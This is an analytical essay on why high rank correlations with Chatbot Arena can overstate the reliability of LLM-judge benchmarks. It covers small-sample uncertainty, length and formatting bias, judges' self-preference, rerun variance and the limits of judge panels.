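Suppose a benchmark ranks 20 systems exactly as Arena does, except that the top four are in reverse order. The first and fourth systems are three places out and the second and third are one place out, so the squared rank differences add up to 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20. Then ρ = 1 − (6 × 20) / (20 × 399) = 0.985. Someone who wanted to know which of the four leading systems is best would get the worst possible answer. The same mistake on lists of different lengths gives:

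| Systems on the list | ρ | τ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1 | −1 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 0.985 | 0.94 |
| 38 | 0.998 | 0.98 |

Arena-Hard's best published result, on 20 systems with style control, was a ρ of 0.986 and a τ of 0.937. These values nearly match the third row, where the top four systems are reversed. Arena-Hard probably didn't reverse them, but we can't rule it out from these two numbers.

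A much cruder benchmark might sort 20 systems correctly into four classes of five, from best to worst, but order them at random within each class. On average, its ρ would be 1 − (5² − 1) / (20² − 1) = 0.94 and its τ would be 0.79. These are close to Arena-Hard's ρ of 0.932 and τ of 0.800 against Arena's general English ranking. Despite its high correlation, the crude benchmark would not help a developer choose between two systems in the same class.

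The effect is easiest to see with the Pearson correlation. Let S be the standard deviation of the systems' Arena ratings and E the standard deviation of the benchmark's errors, measured in the same rating points. If the errors are unrelated to the ratings,

correlation = S / √(S² + E²)

The correlation is higher when the models' ratings are more spread out, even if the benchmark is no more accurate. With errors of 30 points, the correlation is 0.98 for models whose ratings have a standard deviation of 150, 0.89 when the standard deviation is 60, and 0.45 when it is 15.

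τ also depends on how far apart the models are. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for machine learning on tables that contain text, derives the expected τ between two independent benchmarks of the same size. The expected τ rises faster with benchmark size if the models are further apart and the measurements are less noisy. Once the benchmarks are large, the remaining disagreement depends only on the pair of models that is hardest to tell apart. If each benchmark has a probability p of ordering a pair correctly, that pair contributes (2p − 1)² to the expected τ, which is the average of these contributions over all pairs. A pair with p = 0.99 contributes 0.96, and one with p = 0.75 contributes only 0.25. Two unbiased benchmarks can therefore have a low τ if most of the models are similar.

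### Precedents in translation and summarisation

Researchers in machine translation met this problem earlier. They tested automatic metrics by correlating the metrics' scores with human ratings of the systems in an annual competition. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) found in *Tangled up in BLEU* that a few systems much better or worse than the rest could inflate the correlation and make a metric look more trustworthy than it was.

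An invented example shows how far this can go. Six translation systems get these scores:

| System | Human rating | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 74 | 31 |
| B | 73 | 29 |
| C | 72 | 30 |
| D | 71 | 29 |
| E | 70 | 31 |
| F | 40 | 10 |

Among A to E, the metric's correlation with the human ratings is zero. Adding F raises the Pearson correlation to 0.99, because F is far below the other five systems on both the metric and the human ratings. Spearman's ρ rises only to 0.44, since F can't be more than one rank below E however bad it is. Rank correlations therefore partly protect against a single outlier, but not against a group of weak systems.

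Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn also examined earlier reports that metrics stop working for the best systems. They found unstable correlations in small groups of similar systems elsewhere in the ranking too.

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) applied the idea to text summarisation in *Re-examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*. They calculated the correlation only from pairs of systems with similar scores, because those are the systems researchers normally use a metric to compare. For ROUGE, a standard metric based on overlapping words, the correlation was close to zero.

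### How uncertain a correlation from 20 systems is

A correlation is an estimate, and with few systems it is a rough one. Fisher's z-transformation gives an approximate confidence interval. It stretches the scale near 1, where correlations are squeezed together:

z = ½ × ln((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ))

For Spearman's ρ, Bonett and Wright proposed √((1 + ρ²/2) / (n − 3)) as the standard error of Fisher's z, where n is the number of systems. With ρ = 0.94 and n = 20, z is 1.74 and its standard error is 0.29. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction and converting back to ρ gives a 95% interval from about 0.82 to 0.98.

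AlpacaEval's correlation of 0.98 on 38 systems has a confidence interval of about 0.96 to 0.99. In Lin and colleagues' comparison on 14 systems, the interval is about 0.90 to 0.99 for WildBench (ρ = 0.974) and about 0.72 to 0.98 for length-controlled AlpacaEval (ρ = 0.924). These two intervals overlap so much that the order of the benchmarks could easily change with a different set of 14 systems, although a proper test would account for both having ranked the same systems.

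Other benchmark papers report similar uncertainty. In *Benchmark^2* (2026), the bootstrap intervals for how closely a benchmark's ranking of models agrees with those of its peers are typically 0.3 to 0.5 wide. *RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict the effects of changes in companies, compares its ranking of 12 models with their ranking on 33 real changes. The ρ is 0.92, but the lower end of its 95% interval is 0.50.

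*RehearsalBench* also recalculated ρ after leaving out each model in turn, which would be easy to do in Arena comparisons. The lowest value was 0.90, so no single model was responsible for the result. Leaving out one source of real changes, a US bank, lowered ρ to 0.73. Leaving out one model at a time would have caught system F in the translation example, but it wouldn't detect that a whole group of weak models was keeping the correlation high.

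The interval formula also assumes that the systems are independent observations, which they are not. Of the 20 systems that Li and colleagues used to test Arena-Hard, five come from OpenAI, four from Anthropic and three from Mistral. Two others, Tulu 2 70B and Llama 2 70B Chat, started from the same base model. Systems from the same family tend to share training data and writing style, so a judge that overrates one is likely to overrate the others, as Han and Kim's comparison by company suggested. A second system from the same family therefore adds less evidence than one from a different family.

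Survey statisticians roughly correct for grouped data by dividing n by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the size of each group and r is the correlation between errors within a group. With 20 systems in five families of four and r = 0.5, the effective number of systems is 20 / 2.5 = 8, and the interval around 0.94 widens to about 0.60 to 0.99. The true r is unknown, and the correction was designed for averages rather than correlations, so this only indicates how much the dependence might matter.

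### Systems that are close together

Gao and colleagues adapted Deutsch, Dror and Roth's idea to chat models. Their restricted version of Kendall's τ counts a pair of systems only if it meets two conditions:

1. The two Arena ratings differ by no more than u points.
2. The 95% confidence intervals of the two ratings don't overlap.

The second condition removes pairs that Arena's voters couldn't separate either, so a low value is less likely to be due to noise in the votes. Gao and colleagues calculated the restricted τ (τᵤ) from the remaining pairs in the same way as their ordinary τ. They lowered u step by step, from a value that admitted all the pairs to one that admitted only the closest 5%.

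Agreement fell sharply for almost every combination of judge and method. With GPT-4o as the judge and AlpacaEval's prompts, τᵤ was 25 points lower for pairs of systems within about 40 Arena points of each other. Forty points is roughly the gap between Qwen1.5 72B and the March 2023 version of GPT-4, and with that gap voters prefer the stronger system about 56% of the time. GPT-4o's ordinary τ on these prompts was about 0.75 when it simply picked the better response. Without ties, a fall from 0.75 to 0.50 would raise the share of pairs in the wrong order from one in eight to one in four.

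The results for the closest 5% of pairs are unreliable, because the 18 systems form only 153 pairs and 5% of those is about eight. Still, the fall appears with nearly every judge, so it is hard to attribute to chance. It also matters because developers often use these benchmarks to compare two versions of the same model, which rarely differ by as much as 40 points.

Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, found the same pattern without relying on any one judge. They calculated τ between pairs of benchmarks from a collection of more than 40, first for randomly chosen models and then for models next to each other in the ranking. With the same number of models, agreement was lower for neighbouring models, and the difference grew as the groups got smaller. They drew the neighbouring groups from the whole ranking, which again suggests that agreement falls because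 the models are close together rather than because they are good. They also remark that benchmarks almost never agree on the top three models.

### Choosing a set-up for its correlation

Arena-Hard differs from AlpacaEval in its prompts, its five-point scale and several other ways, so a comparison of their correlations can't show which difference helped. Gao and colleagues varied the parts separately. They combined 12 judges and two sets of prompts with 12 ways of asking for verdicts and turning them into a ranking, or 288 combinations in all. On the same 18 systems, ρ ranged from −0.44 to 0.96. Some of the values were:

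| Judge and method | AlpacaEval prompts | Arena-Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, picks the better response | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o, average of single scores | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, picks the better response | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, average of single scores | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, median of single scores | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, single scores turned into comparisons | 0.88 | 0.72 |
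| Mixtral 8x7B, picks the better response | 0.53 | 0.74 |

The three methods based on Llama's single scores use the same verdicts. Gao and colleagues found that averaging did so badly with smaller open models because these judges gave most responses nearly the same score. The average over all prompts is then a weak indicator of which system is better. If two systems' scores are instead compared on each prompt, even a tiny difference counts as a win, and a Bradley–Terry model can combine these wins.

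Gao and colleagues conclude that Arena-Hard's prompts always give a higher correlation than AlpacaEval's. Their table supports this in every row but the sixth. For most of the strong judges, a stronger baseline gave a worse ranking, perhaps because nearly every system loses to a very strong opponent, which makes the systems harder to tell apart.

With so many options, a developer can try several set-ups and publish the one with the highest ρ. Some of that set-up's advantage will be due to which systems happened to be on the list. Suppose 20 set-ups would each reach a ρ of 0.90 over a very large collection of systems, and a developer tests each one on 20 systems. If their chance errors were independent, the best set-up would score about 0.96 on average, but only 0.90 on new systems. Real set-ups tested on the same systems share much of their chance error, which reduces the inflation but doesn't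 eliminate it.

The usual protection is to choose the set-up on some systems and report its correlation on others. *EvalBuilder* (2026) does this in an evaluation where language models construct small benchmarks meant to reproduce the ranking of a larger one. While building a benchmark, the language model can query only some of the ranked models and can't see the reference scores of the rest. The evaluation then tests whether the agreement extends to the held-out models. Dubois and colleagues chose their length correction without this protection, as did Lin and colleagues when they chose K.

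### Separability, agreement and the Brier score

Li and colleagues object to Spearman's ρ for two reasons. It ignores the uncertainty in both rankings, so it treats a lead that could be noise like one that is certain. It also ignores how large a lead is. They propose three measures to use together. The first is separability, the share of pairs that a benchmark can tell apart:

separability = pairs with non-overlapping 95% confidence intervals / all pairs

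Separability doesn't involve human votes. The other two metrics are the agreement score, on which Arena-Hard got 89.1%, and the Brier score. A benchmark that gave every pair a probability of 0.5 would get a Brier score of 0.25.

Li and colleagues' results for 20 systems include MT-Bench, an older set of 80 two-part questions on which GPT-4 gives each response a mark out of 10:

| Measure | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
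|---|---|---|---|
| ρ | 0.932 | 0.899 | 0.919 |
| τ | 0.800 | 0.642 | 0.779 |
| Separability | 87.4% | 22.6% | 83.2% |
| Agreement | 90.9% | 26.6% | 82.5% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.069 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

MT-Bench is their main evidence against ρ. Its ρ is only slightly lower than those of the other two benchmarks, but it separates only about 43 of the 190 pairs, fewer than a quarter. Arena separates 163 pairs (85.8%), and an agreement of 26.6% over those pairs also comes to about 43. MT-Bench must therefore have been right about practically every pair it separated. Its low agreement reflects wide confidence intervals rather than mistakes, and more questions would probably have raised it.

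The benchmarks rank differently by Brier score. MT-Bench ranks above AlpacaEval, even though it separates far fewer pairs, because its forecasts are less confident and some of AlpacaEval's confident forecasts are wrong. In the blog post, Li and colleagues also scored a random sample of 20,000 human votes on the same systems, which had a Brier score of 0.08. By this measure, Arena-Hard predicted Arena's ranking about as well as roughly 2,000 votes per system would.

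These measures are more informative than ρ, but they also have weaknesses. The intervals reflect only chance variation in the verdicts, so a strongly biased judge can have excellent separability. Requiring that two intervals don't overlap is also stricter than testing the difference directly. If two scores each have a margin of ±2 points, their intervals separate only when the gap exceeds 4 points, but a gap of about 2.8 points is already significant if the errors are independent.

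The choice of models still affects all three. A list of models with a wider range of quality has more pairs that are easy to separate and forecast.

### AlpacaEval's 0.98 on a different list

Dubois and colleagues reported a ρ of 0.98 for length-controlled AlpacaEval. Li and colleagues' paper gives 0.919 in its table, and 0.881 against Arena's style-controlled ranking for hard prompts. The blog post gives 0.908 for the same 20 systems as the table. A reader might conclude from these lower figures that Arena-Hard's developers found AlpacaEval much worse than its own developers claimed.

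Converting the correlations into rank differences suggests that the typical error is nearly the same on both lists. A ρ of 0.98 on 38 systems corresponds to a root mean square displacement of 2.2 places, and a ρ of 0.919 on 20 systems corresponds to 2.3 places, which is a larger part of the shorter list. Li and colleagues used the top 20 Arena systems that also appeared on AlpacaEval's leaderboard, so their list leaves out weaker systems that are easy to place. The 0.881 corresponds to a larger displacement, 2.8 places, measured against a ranking based on somewhat different criteria.

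So both figures can be right, but neither depends on AlpacaEval alone. A claim like "0.98 with Arena" is incomplete without the number of systems, how far apart they are and which Arena ranking they come from.

### Changing the models or the reference

Perlitz and colleagues measured how much the choice of models affects the rank correlation τ across many benchmarks. With small sets of models, the standard deviation of τ across random selections approached 0.25. Between Arena and MT-Bench, τ could range from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on the selection.

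The correlation also depends on the reference benchmark. With 20 randomly chosen models, the version of AlpacaEval without length control had a τ of 0.82 with Arena but only 0.57 with MT-Bench, although all three are supposed to measure how well a model answers open-ended requests. MT-Bench itself had a τ of 0.87 with Arena. Validating AlpacaEval against MT-Bench instead of Arena would have given much weaker support for its judge.

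Perlitz and colleagues found that Pearson correlations were about 0.2 higher than τ for the same data. On their fitted line, a τ of 0.5 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of 0.64. A fixed threshold such as 0.8 is therefore much easier to pass with Pearson than with τ, yet papers have used the same threshold for both.

They make four recommendations:

- Use at least ten models, chosen at random from the whole range.
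- Report agreement separately for groups of different sizes, such as 5, 10 and 20 neighbouring models.
- Combine several suitable benchmarks into one reference.
- Judge a correlation by comparing it with those that other benchmarks achieve against the same reference, and accept it unless it is more than one standard deviation below their average.

Choosing the models, reference and measure in this way reduced the standard deviation of the results from 0.31 to 0.10. Averaging Arena with other benchmarks gives a steadier target, but the average no longer represents human votes, which is a problem for judges that are meant to stand in for people. The last recommendation also sets a relative standard, so a benchmark can pass because its competitors are equally poor.

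### Exam scores and release dates as predictors

A judge's correlation with Arena means more if simpler methods can't match it. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, is simpler because it has an answer key and needs no judge. In Perlitz and colleagues' data, MMLU had a τ of 0.76 with Arena, compared with 0.82 for AlpacaEval. With 20 models and no ties, MMLU would order about 23 pairs differently from Arena, and AlpacaEval about 17. The Hugging Face Open LLM Leaderboard, which combines several exams, had a τ of only 0.36.

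In *Chatbot Arena Estimate*, Spangher, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to predict Arena scores from exam questions alone. They tested 14 models on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions about general knowledge, college mathematics, computer science and social bias. The combined score had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with Arena, compared with 0.77 for MMLU. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the questions are very different from what people ask a chatbot.

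The 0.92 correlation has two of the problems described above. Spangher and colleagues tried several ways of combining the questions and kept the one that correlated best with Arena. They also seem to have used fewer than 14 models. If they used the standard test for a Pearson correlation, their p-values correspond to about nine models for the combined score and twelve for MMLU. The 95% confidence intervals would then be about 0.66 to 0.98 for the combined score and 0.35 to 0.93 for MMLU, so the combined score may not correlate better with Arena than MMLU does.

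Exam scores probably predict Arena rankings because models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks Through Perplexity in the Wild* describes the correlations between models' results as "uniformly high" across 89 benchmarks and 32 models. In *Benchmark^2*, a test of following precise instructions and a test of emotional understanding correlate at τ = 0.80. A benchmark can correlate well with Arena without measuring what Arena's voters care about, as long as it distinguishes generally strong models from weak ones.

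Release date is a cruder predictor. Twelve of the systems in Li and colleagues' April 2024 table have a date in their names. Ranking these from newest to oldest gives a ρ of about 0.56 with their Arena-Hard scores, used here in place of Arena ratings. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 lowers the correlation most, because it is the second oldest of the twelve but has the fourth-highest score. The dates cover only 13 months. The correlation would probably be higher over several years, because newer systems would have a larger advantage.

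None of this means that the judges contribute nothing. Kendall's partial τ estimates how well two rankings agree once a third has been taken into account. For a judge J, Arena A and MMLU M, it is

partial τ = (τ_JA − τ_JM × τ_AM) / √((1 − τ_JM²) × (1 − τ_AM²))

AlpacaEval has a τ of 0.75 with MMLU, so its partial τ with Arena, controlling for MMLU, is (0.82 − 0.75 × 0.76) / 0.43, or about 0.58. The same calculation gives 0.70 for MT-Bench. These values are rough because Perlitz and colleagues may have selected a different 20 models for each pair of benchmarks. Still, both judges seem to capture a good deal of Arena voters' preferences that MMLU doesn't measure. For AlpacaEval, the partial τ of 0.58 describes that contribution better than the full τ of 0.82.

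## Judge biases that a matching ranking can hide

Exam scores can predict much of Arena's ranking, and so can features that aren't abilities. If better models also write longer, tidier answers, a judge that rewards length and formatting will rank the models much as people do, even if it can hardly tell a good answer from a bad one.

### When quality and length rise together

Suppose a judge always picks the longer response, and that among five invented systems, A to E, the better ones write longer responses. Two more systems arrive later. F gives excellent, concise answers, and G is a copy of E that pads every answer until it is longer than any other system's.

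| System | Average length in words | People: first five | Judge: first five | People: all seven | Judge: all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 620 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 540 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 470 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 390 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| E | 300 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| F | 280 | – | – | 1 | 7 |
| G | 700 | – | – | 7 | 1 |

The judge's ρ is 1 on the first five systems but −0.29 on all seven. The judge is the same in both cases, and nobody could have found the problem from the first five rankings alone.

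Real judges also respond to quality, which makes the problem harder to see. Suppose a judge scores each system by adding up its quality and its average length, with weights q and l. Quality and length are on scales with the same spread, r is the correlation between them across the systems, and people care only about quality. Then

correlation with people = (q + l × r) / √(q² + l² + 2 × q × l × r)

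Three judges with different weights would get these results:

| r between quality and length | Quality counts three times as much | Equal weights | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.94 | 0.50 | −0.50 |

In the top row, a judge that gives as much weight to length as to quality reaches a correlation of 0.97, which most benchmark developers would be happy to publish. With 20 systems, the confidence interval around a correlation this high is wide enough that the three judges might be impossible to tell apart. The differences between their correlations become clear only as r falls.

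Several things can make r fall. Developers may lengthen their systems' answers because a leaderboard rewards longer answers, as happened with AlpacaEval before its length correction. A company may train a strong model to be brief. Or someone may compare two versions of one model after a change in training that altered its style but left its quality about the same. Those versions differ in little besides length, so a judge that did well on a wide range of systems may be deciding between them on length alone.

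The formula assumes that people don't care about length. If they do, the judge's preference about length partly matches theirs, and only the excess counts as bias.

### How far presentation moves a verdict

To separate the effects of quality and style, researchers can rewrite a response to change its presentation but not its content, then ask the judge again. *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports on a preprint from Microsoft and Yonsei University that did this. When the researchers recast answers as comprehensive lists, GPT-4o reversed its choice in 39.4% of cases. The average reversal rate over five features of presentation was 28.6%, and in separate tests, changes in length reversed GPT-4o's choice 36.6% of the time. Rewrites can unintentionally alter the content a little, and close comparisons are easier to reverse, but these rates are too high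 for presentation to matter only as a tie-breaker.

Judges differ in their length bias. Soumik's *Judging the Judges*, a separate paper from Thakur and colleagues' trivia study of the same name, tested five judges from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. On a scale where 0 means no preference and positive values mean a preference for the longer response, Llama and two Gemini models scored between 0.24 and 0.44. GPT-4o was almost neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter response at −0.12.

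The judges agreed more about formatting. Soumik found style biases from 0.10 to 0.76, mostly in favour of Markdown (simple codes that produce headings, bold type and lists) over plain prose. Position bias was at most 0.04. When one response was actually cut off, all five judges preferred the complete one in 88% to 100% of cases, so they weren't judging by length alone.

If the better systems on a leaderboard tend to write longer answers, Llama's preference for long answers would raise its correlation with human rankings and Claude's preference for short ones would lower it, regardless of their other strengths as judges. A developer who chooses the judge with the highest ρ could therefore be selecting for length bias. A length correction estimated from one judge's verdicts also may not suit another judge.

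Written criteria don't fully determine a judge's verdicts. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025), Feuer and colleagues studied verdicts from four judges on Arena-Hard, using a five-criterion rubric and two groups of systems. About 55% of the variance in the verdicts was unexplained. Some of it may be random error, and some may be a consistent preference for something the rubric doesn't mention.

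The final ranking gives each system one number, whatever the verdicts were based on, so it doesn't show how much each bias affected them. Feuer and colleagues also criticise Elo-style scores for exaggerating the distinctions between systems and for ruling out circular preferences.

Longer answers are not always better, even when no one has rewritten them. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, compared ten models on AlpacaEval's prompts and expected Claude Opus 4.5 to do better than Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba. All three judges put Qwen ahead, but its answers averaged 2,577 characters and Opus's averaged 1,471. When Ayyagari kept only the prompts where a model's answer was within 25% of the baseline's length, two of the judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, preferred Opus. Under another length adjustment, the order again depended on the judge.

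Length did not explain every such case. The judges also preferred a Qwen model with 80 billion parameters to the one with 235 billion. The smaller model wrote longer answers, but it stayed ahead with every judge under both length adjustments. Longer answers from the winner are therefore a reason to check whether length decided the result, but they don't prove that it did.

Even a reply with no useful content has obtained high win rates on these benchmarks. In a trade press article, *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, Lagonsin (2026) describes Google's guidance on how to audit a judge. The guidance lists faults to look for, including a preference for longer answers, too much weight on grammar or formatting, and higher scores for models related to the judge.

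### Judges and their own responses

A judge may also score a response higher because the judge itself wrote it. Panickssery and colleagues found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could distinguish their own texts from those of people and other models better than chance. When they fine-tuned models to change how well they recognised their own texts, the strength of this self-preference increased linearly with recognition.

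Rank correlation is poorly suited to detecting self-preference. If a judge ranks 20 systems perfectly, except that it moves itself from fourth place to first, ρ is still 0.991. If the judge already belongs in first place, its self-preference doesn't change the ranking, and ρ stays at 1.

The bias can still be large. In *Self-Preference of AI Judges*, published on 30 September 2026, Arena's team reported that judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. This increase is relative, so if voters preferred a model's responses in 40% of its battles, that model, as a judge with this bias, would prefer them in 68%.

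A strong model's responses should win often, so a high rate of voting for itself is not by itself evidence of bias, and it is sensible to compare the judge with voters. But the comparison can't show why they differ. A model that writes thorough answers may also prefer thorough answers from anyone, and so favour its own work without recognising it. The system is ranked too high whether or not the judge recognises its own work, but the cause matters when choosing a remedy. Hiding authorship would help only against recognition, and these judges already don't see any names.

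Several recent papers try to separate self-preference from real differences in quality. They use different substitutes for the true quality of a response:

- Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, use tasks with checkable answers. A judge that prefers its own correct answer to somebody else's wrong one has good grounds. If its own answer is the wrong one, the preference does harm.
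- Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, compare the judge's scores with "gold" judgments that stand in for the response's actual quality.
- Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, use human ratings, and don't assume that judges and people use the rating scale in the same way. A judge might give every response one point more than people do, which is leniency and leaves the ranking alone. If it gives its own responses two points more, the extra point is self-bias. Across nine judges, they found bias in favour of a judge's own responses and also in favour of models from the same family.

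Even when the correct answers are known, a judge that picks its own wrong answer isn't necessarily showing self-preference. A judge that couldn't solve a problem often can't recognise the right solution either, so it may only be guessing. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) therefore also measure how often the judge picks a wrong answer from another model. If a judge wrongly picks its own answer in 40% of cases and another model's in 38%, only two percentage points can be attributed to self-preference. When they applied this baseline to 37,448 queries, only 51% of the initial findings of self-preference remained statistically significant. They estimate that removing this confound could reduce measurement error by 89.6%.

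Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested whether models favor their own responses over equally good ones. They had 20 models answer 100 questions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and a chat version of GPT-5 scored each response from 0 to 10 for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. Two responses counted as equally good if their average scores were no more than 0.25 apart. Each of the 20 models then judged such pairs. The researchers measured the share of pairs in which a model chose its own response, then subtracted a baseline calculated from pairs that contained none of its responses, to remove the effects of position and general taste in style.

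The study included only judges that could pick the better response at least 80% of the time when the scores were 2.5 points or more apart. Without this condition, a judge that chose at random would have appeared unbiased. More capable models were no less biased, and by some measures of capability they were more biased. Asking the judge to compare the responses on one dimension at a time reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

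The method's weak point is that language models also decide which responses are equal in quality. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same response, more than twice the 0.25-point threshold that separates equal from unequal. Yang and colleagues reduce this noise by averaging the two scores. They also had three experts group 1,000 hard-to-distinguish responses by quality, and the automatic labels matched the experts' on 79.8% of pairs. That is respectable for hard cases, but about one pair in five still had a doubtful label. If a judge correctly credits its own response for strengths that GPT-5 and Gemini missed, the method will count this as bias.

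Some tests find little self-preference. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested four models on revising texts to meet instructions, including texts that they really had written themselves. Whether a text meets such an instruction is checkable, so there is less room for taste. It would be convenient if the bias simply grew as tasks became more open-ended, but Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, found that judges favoured stories from their own model family only slightly, and stories are about as open-ended as a task can be. (His post describes one person's experiment, so it shouldn't count for too much.)

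Self-preference therefore can't be subtracted from every benchmark as a constant. Even its direction varies between companies: Han and Kim found that OpenAI's Luna favoured Anthropic's systems, while Anthropic's own Haiku marked them down. A developer has to measure self-preference for the specific judge, task and systems, which a correlation over the whole list doesn't do.

### The same judge again, and a different judge

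Developers usually try to make a judge repeatable by fixing the model version and setting its temperature to zero, which tells it to choose the most probable next word every time. Ayyagari, who works at Google, tested how well this works with four judges that he ran through Google's cloud platform. He generated ten models' responses once, then had each judge evaluate the same responses ten times. The third column below covers AlpacaEval without length control, and the last one counts neighbouring places in the Arena-Hard ranking whose order remained statistically uncertain:

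| Judge | Verdicts differing between two runs: Arena-Hard | Verdicts differing between two runs: AlpacaEval | Neighbouring places unresolved, of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not complete | 7 |

On Arena-Hard, Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs for 87.5% of comparisons. For the other 12.5%, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. Those comparisons were presumably between answers of similar quality, though an ambiguous prompt could also make a judge's verdicts vary.

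Haiku would probably be less steady in a closer contest than its 0.13% implies. In a pilot where it compared two Gemini models with each other, its verdicts differed in 2.9% of cases. In the main test the opponent was always Arena-Hard's baseline from March 2023, which may have been too easy to beat for many comparisons to be close. The required output format also changed between the two tests, so the opponent may not fully explain the difference.

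Even Gemini's inconsistent verdicts had little effect on its ranking. Its top model, top three and top five were the same in all ten runs, and no model went from beating the baseline to losing to it. Sonnet 4.5's ranking was less stable. The same model always came first, but on Arena-Hard at least 51% of pairs of runs differed in which models made the top three. A small lead can disappear on a rerun even if the overall ranking hardly changes.

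The numbers in the last column have a different cause. Haiku's judgments were almost perfectly repeatable, but seven of nine neighbouring places were still unresolved. Ayyagari calculated that five to seven places would remain unresolved on Arena-Hard even if each judge were perfectly repeatable and only the choice of prompts could affect the result. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from having only 500 prompts, so rerunning the judge can't remove it.

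Changing the judge had a much larger effect than repeating it. These are Kendall's τ values between the rankings of the ten models, with the number of Arena-Hard pairs (out of 45) that two judges put in opposite orders:

| Judges | τ on Arena-Hard | Pairs in opposite orders | τ on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Haiku | 0.87 | 3 | 0.87 |
| Gemini and Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 8 | 0.96 |
| Gemini and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.42 | 13 | not complete |
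| Haiku and Sonnet 4.5 | 0.78 | 5 | 0.91 |
| Haiku and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.56 | 10 | not complete |
| Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.78 | 5 | not complete |

Gemini and the two Sonnet judges thus disagreed about 18% to 29% of the pairs on Arena-Hard. This limits how well they can match people, even though the study involved no human votes. The largest disagreement, 29%, is 13 of the 45 pairs, and a human ranking can agree with only one of the two judges on each of them. At least one of those judges must therefore differ from the human ranking on seven or more pairs, so its τ with that ranking can't exceed 1 − 2 × 7 / 45 = 0.69, though we don't know which judge this applies to.

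Two judges can both correlate highly with Arena's human rankings and still disagree considerably with each other. If each has a ρ of 0.9 with Arena, the ρ between them could be as low as 2 × 0.9² − 1 = 0.62. Someone choosing between close competitors could then get a different recommendation from each judge.

Ayyagari also listed 15 expected results in advance, such as a company's larger model beating its smaller one. Twelve of them held in all ten of Gemini's runs, but only eight held in every run of every judge that evaluated them. The expectations came mostly from public leaderboards and how companies position their models, so a judge that contradicted one wasn't necessarily wrong. One of the disputed results may involve self-preference. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked itself above Qwen3-235B on Arena-Hard, while all three Claude judges ranked Qwen higher.

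Truncated answers may also explain that result and some of the disagreement in the table. Ayyagari limited responses to 2,048 tokens, which cut off some of the longer Arena-Hard answers, and the judges may have penalised incomplete answers differently. Agreement was higher on AlpacaEval, where prompts mostly need shorter answers. With only ten models, the τ of 0.42 isn't statistically different from zero, and the share of reversed pairs could easily change in a repeat of the study.

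### Why a panel of judges may add little

When judges disagree, taking the majority verdict of several works well if they make their mistakes independently. For example, if five judges are each wrong 30% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only 16% of the time.

Now suppose the judges share a weakness. On 20% of the prompts, the worse response has better formatting and every judge falls for it. On the other 80%, each judge independently makes a mistake 12.5% of the time. A single judge is still wrong on 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 30% of all prompts, so nobody testing the judges one by one would notice a difference. As a panel they do much worse:

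| Judges on the panel | Majority wrong: independent mistakes | Majority wrong: shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 16% | 21% |
| 11 | 8% | 20% |

Adding judges removes the mistakes they make separately, but it cannot bring the error below the 20% they share. The correction for related systems on a leaderboard roughly estimates the loss. The mistakes in this example have a correlation of about 0.58 between judges, so for averaging, 11 judges are equivalent to 11 / (1 + 10 × 0.58), or about 1.6 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of them would be equivalent to only 1 / 0.58, or about 1.7.

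When all twelve judges on Arena's panel agreed, voters sided with them only 60.6% of the time. The judges may share a taste that many voters don't, or people may divide about 60 to 40 on these battles, with all twelve judges on the side of the majority. Either way, a unanimous panel is a poor guide to what a particular user will prefer.

In *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, AICET, a centre at the National University of Singapore, found that judges shared a tendency to accept almost everything when asked to accept or reject single outputs. They recognised fewer than a quarter of the invalid outputs, but their overall accuracy looked good because most outputs were valid. Majority voting helped only marginally.

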